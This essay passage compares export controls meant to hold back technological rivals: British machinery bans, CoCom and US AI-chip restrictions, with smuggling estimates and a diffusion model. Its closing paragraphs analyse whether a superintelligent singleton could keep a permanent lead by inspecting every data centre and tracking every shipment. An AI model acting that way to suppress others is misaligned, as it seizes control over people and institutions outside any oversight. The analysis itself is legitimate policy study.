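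From the 1770s Parliament banned the export of textile machinery, and in the mid-1780s it extended the law to tools for working metal. Skilled workers could not legally leave to practise their trades abroad. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) studied how the policy worked up to 1843, using the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of the effort. He found that the policy became more and more contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' great ingenuity.

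Technology was hard to contain partly because workers could memorize it and take it abroad. Samuel Slater had been an apprentice in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machines. He sailed to America in 1789 without revealing his trade, and by the end of 1790 he had built working copies in Rhode Island, largely from memory. Arkwright had opened his first water-powered mill in 1771, so America lagged by about 19 years. French agents also recruited British workers, and smugglers shipped machines in pieces. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, learned a lot just by touring British mills around 1811, and his company had its own power looms running within a few years.

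Parliament ended the ban on emigration in 1824. Hansard, the record of its debates, prints a committee's resolutions calling the emigration laws "both unjust and impolitic" and recommending their entire repeal. The committee wanted more evidence about machinery, and the ban on exporting many textile machines lasted until 1843. For 19 years, a British mechanic could legally go to France and build machines that his old employer was banned from sending there.

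Machine makers bore much of the ban's cost. In Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, an MP described manufacturers who had orders worth £20,000 that they were not allowed to fill, while unemployed workmen starved around them. He complained that skilled machine builders were emigrating every day to supply foreigners with goods that Britain could have sold. In *On the Exportation of Machinery*, a chapter of his 1832 book, the mathematician Charles Babbage likewise described the ban as a sacrifice of the machine makers' interests. Both men opposed the ban, and neither estimated what it might have been worth to the owners of British cotton mills.

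Jeremy's verdict is about enforcement and doesn't establish how long the laws delayed foreign factories. The effect of the bans is hard to isolate because the wars with France between 1793 and 1815 also obstructed trade and travel. Slater needed only about a year after arriving to get spinning machinery running, which suggests that the bans could delay a foreign industry until a competent mechanic got out, but could do little after that. Britain kept its industrial lead for decades after the ban on exporting machinery ended in 1843. The United States and Germany later overtook it, largely in steel, chemicals and electrical goods, which a ban on textile machinery would not have affected.

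### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies agreed on lists of goods to keep from communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Jamestown Foundation (2023) says the lists covered a broad range of goods and technology with ready military uses, such as metal products for making artillery or precision machine tools. After China entered the Korean War, the allies imposed stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union, through a separate committee that they merged into CoCom in 1957.

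CoCom's stated aim was modest. In 1987 a panel of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, wrote that the aim was to deny the Soviet bloc the most advanced Western technology "or at least to delay" its arrival, so that the bloc could not narrow the gap in military systems.

The Soviet Union acquired a great deal of Western technology despite export controls. The National Academies reported that between 1976 and 1980 the Soviet Union met more than 3,500 specific requests from its industrial ministries for Western equipment and documents. By the Soviets' own estimate, about 70% of the items they acquired in the West were under these controls. This is a share of what they acquired, so it does not show how often attempts to evade the controls succeeded or how much the Soviets wanted and failed to get.

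The most notorious leak became public in 1987. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, had supplied their electronic controls. American officials said the equipment helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that the scandal had weakened a campaign in Washington to relax export controls. The United States needed its allies to enforce those restrictions, and a single company in an allied country could undo years of work on one military technology.

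The Soviet Union did stay behind, but perhaps mostly for domestic reasons. According to the American Foreign Service Association's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, analysts widely blamed the technology gap on Soviet bureaucracy rather than American restrictions, because the bureaucracy slowed the spread of new methods at home. The economist Morris Bornstein concluded in 1985 that Western technology had raised Soviet productivity only modestly because industry struggled to absorb it. Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found many unused, while 85% of design offices still copied drawings by hand.

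The controls may still have achieved something. In the diffusion model, suppose again that the leader grows at 5% a year and the rival at 2% on its own. If poor absorption cuts the rate of diffusion from 10% to 4%, the lead settles at 2.1 to 1. If controls then halve the remaining diffusion, the lead rises to 4.5 to 1. If the rival's industry were efficient, the same controls would cut diffusion from 10% to 5%, and the lead would be only 1.8 to 1. Bad management and export controls can therefore strengthen each other's effects. But blocking technology made no difference if it would have stood idle like the photocopiers.

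The controls also hurt the leader's own economy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, the 1987 panel estimated that they cost the United States 188,000 jobs and $9 billion a year, about 0.2% of American output at the time. The article also reported that the panel found the controls had not significantly improved national security and were damaging relations with allies. Still, the National Academies affirmed a "compelling justification" for controls on security grounds and considered a strictly numerical comparison of costs and benefits impossible. The panel wanted the United States to bring its rules into line with those of its allies.

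Soviet economic growth slowed in the controls' later decades, but if analysts were right about the bureaucracy, the controls caused little of the slowdown. The controls probably did delay particular weapons. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so nobody found out whether the allies could have maintained the controls indefinitely.

### The American chip controls

The policy Sullivan announced in September 2022 replaced a limit that rose as American chips improved. Suppose each generation of chips is twice as powerful as the last. If the United States always keeps China two generations behind, the best chip China can buy is a quarter as powerful as the best American one, and it improves just as fast. If the United States fixes the limit instead, China's best legal chip stays the same while American chips improve. After four more generations, the best American chip is 64 times as powerful as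 China's, up from four times. A fixed limit therefore holds China down unless China can get chips some other way.

The first US controls, in October 2022, limited chips' arithmetic performance and how fast they exchange data. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes how the American company Nvidia, which designs most of the world's leading AI chips, responded by designing chips for the Chinese market that stayed just inside the limits. The H800 had about the same arithmetic performance as the banned H100 but exchanged data more slowly. Chinese customers bought roughly 116,000 H800s before the US government closed this loophole in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the arithmetic power of its H200 but enough memory bandwidth to be good at running trained models.

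Since then, Washington has both tightened and relaxed the rules. The main changes come from the law firm client alert Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) and from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026):

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Sellers need licences to send China advanced chips | Tighter |
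| October 2023 | Stricter limits cover the H800 | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets out worldwide licensing for advanced chips | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Sellers need licences for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Government declines to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Government lifts the restrictions on the H20 | Looser |
| December 2025 | Government agrees to H200 sales to approved customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States | Looser |
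| January 2026 | Officials may consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | New rule covers remote access and five more countries | Tighter |

The Commerce Department has also suspended a rule, introduced in September 2025, that extended some restrictions to affiliates of firms on American blacklists. The suspension began that November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs it until January 10, 2027.

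The H200 decision partly brought back the sliding scale Sullivan had rejected, under which Chinese companies could buy an older generation of chips but not the newest. The H200 has nearly seven times the arithmetic power of the H20, which the same administration had restricted eight months earlier, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that months passed before Chinese companies could order H200s, and then only for particular institutions and uses.

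The rule of November 19, 2026 covers chips that never enter China. Sellers need a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count together. Data centres already over it have 90 days to obtain a licence. Because of the risk of smuggling, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for sales to qualifying American companies. It formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its category for controlling the files that make up a trained model.

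### How much computing power got through

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power depend on what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts official purchases, its *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records, and ChinaTalk tries to add up every source.

| What the estimate counts | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, leaving out smuggled and rented ones (end of 2025) | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
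| Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including those it makes | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| All chips that Chinese companies can use, including smuggled and rented ones | About 14% | ChinaTalk |

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use computing power equivalent to 2.8 million H100s. They rented about 36% of it abroad, while 32% came from Chinese-made chips, 16% from legal imports and 16% from smuggling. So more than half came from smuggling or from rentals that the rules did not yet cover. The total could plausibly be between 1.8 million and 4.8 million, although a separate estimate based on what Chinese models would need was also nearly 2.8 million.

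Smuggling grew as the rules tightened. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 159,000 H100s into China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, with very wide margins of error. Its central estimate for the total, 660,000, would be about a third of the computing power inside China. Smugglers charge for the risk. In the two deals for which Epoch AI gives both prices, chips worth $50 million resold for $103 million, and chips worth $180 million resold for $230 million. In these deals, the ban worked like a tax of roughly 30% to 110%.

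A more recent estimate suggests that even this is too low. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, more than many nuclear reactors produce, have ended up in China. Part of the evidence is that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it is sent next, so the gap shows that servers pass through other countries. Many of them are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But some shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 a server, and only AI servers usually cost that much.

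China's own production of AI chips is growing from a small base. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading designer, to make 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million much more powerful chips, so the total computing power of Huawei's chips will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. About a third of Huawei's chips for 2026 also depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

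The best Chinese models trail the American frontier by only about seven months, while Huawei's chips are about four years behind. Distillation and better algorithms explain some of the difference, and smuggled and rented American chips explain more of it. A leader that cares about what its rival's AI can do may therefore gain much less from chip controls than the gap in chips suggests.

### Delayed effects or faster self-sufficiency

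Supporters of the controls argue that they are only now taking effect. Chinese companies could legally buy chips nearly as good as the best until October 2023, and Huawei built its best chip of 2025 with processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign components in 2026. If it then has to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that AI chips need, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire cites a similar gap to argue that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

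A projected fall from 4% to 1% in two years would mean that Huawei's output was growing much more slowly than its rival's. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If Nvidia kept up that pace, Huawei's output would grow by only about 25% a year. But part of the fall comes from the one-time loss of the stockpile. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's advantage in high-bandwidth memory supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. By then the weaker performance of Huawei's chips would be the larger problem, because Nvidia would get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory, up from nearly three times.

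The opposing argument is that the controls gave China the motive to build its own chip industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links stronger American controls with faster Chinese chip production, and suggests that scarcity pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient models. Developers now run some models on Chinese chips and have begun to train a few on them. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports Huawei founder Ren Zhengfei's claim that he leads more than 2,000 companies that aim to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028.

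In *The Great Decoupling*, Park cites a projection that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market will drop from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, while Huawei takes about half. Huawei's gains at home do not show that it is catching up in chips, because a company can gain market share simply because its main competitor's government has stopped that competitor from selling.

The timing does not prove that export controls caused the growth in Chinese chip production, since China had announced plans to replace foreign chips well before 2022. But the controls probably made those plans more urgent, and relaxing them did not reverse the effect. When the United States allowed Nvidia to sell H20 chips to China again in July 2025, the Chinese government restricted the imports itself. Nvidia had sold China almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the ban, and American companies may not get such customers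 back.

Both arguments can be right, since a control may have both effects at once. In the diffusion example, a policy that halves diffusion still increases the lead unless it raises the rival's own growth from 2% to more than 3.5% a year. A policy that raised the rival's own growth above the leader's 5% would be much worse for the leader, because the rival could then overtake.

### Growth rates, delays and what a stronger leader could do

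Only the chip controls show signs of having changed a rival's growth rate, and only at some levels of the industry. China's official share of AI computing power has fallen, and Huawei's output may soon grow much more slowly than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects the performance of individual Chinese chips to lag by a steady three to four years until at least 2030, which looks more like a delay than slower growth. The lag in AI models has not clearly grown. British bans probably only delayed the opening of factories abroad, and CoCom probably mainly delayed the arrival of particular weapons.

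The difference may be how many people can pass the technology on. Thousands of British mechanics knew how to build a spinning machine, and any of them could leave. Only a handful of companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, so a few governments can withhold both. Finished chips are easier to move, which led to the rentals and smuggling.

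These cases are a poor guide to what a far stronger leader could do. People remember them partly because the leaks make good stories, and a rival that a leader held down completely may never have become important enough to be recognized as one. Rome did end Carthage's rivalry in 146 BC, but by destroying the city rather than by controlling exports. There are also only three cases. If such policies succeeded half the time, all three would still fail one time in eight.

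The leaders were also weak in ways that a singleton would not be. Britain could not search every traveller, and it had no authority over an artisan who had reached Rhode Island. The United States had to persuade Japan and Norway to cooperate during the Cold War, and now has to persuade the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines. Its own companies also wanted to sell to the rivals it was trying to hold back. A superintelligent machine that could inspect every data centre and track every shipment would have none of these problems, though its rivals might be far more capable than Huawei.

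The record is also too short to test whether a lead can be made permanent. The British bans on machinery, CoCom and the chip controls together cover a little under 120 years. A policy with a 1% chance of failing each year would still have about a 30% chance of lasting that long without a failure. Even a perfect record would therefore have been very little evidence that a leader could keep the yearly risk of failure as low as a permanent lead requires.
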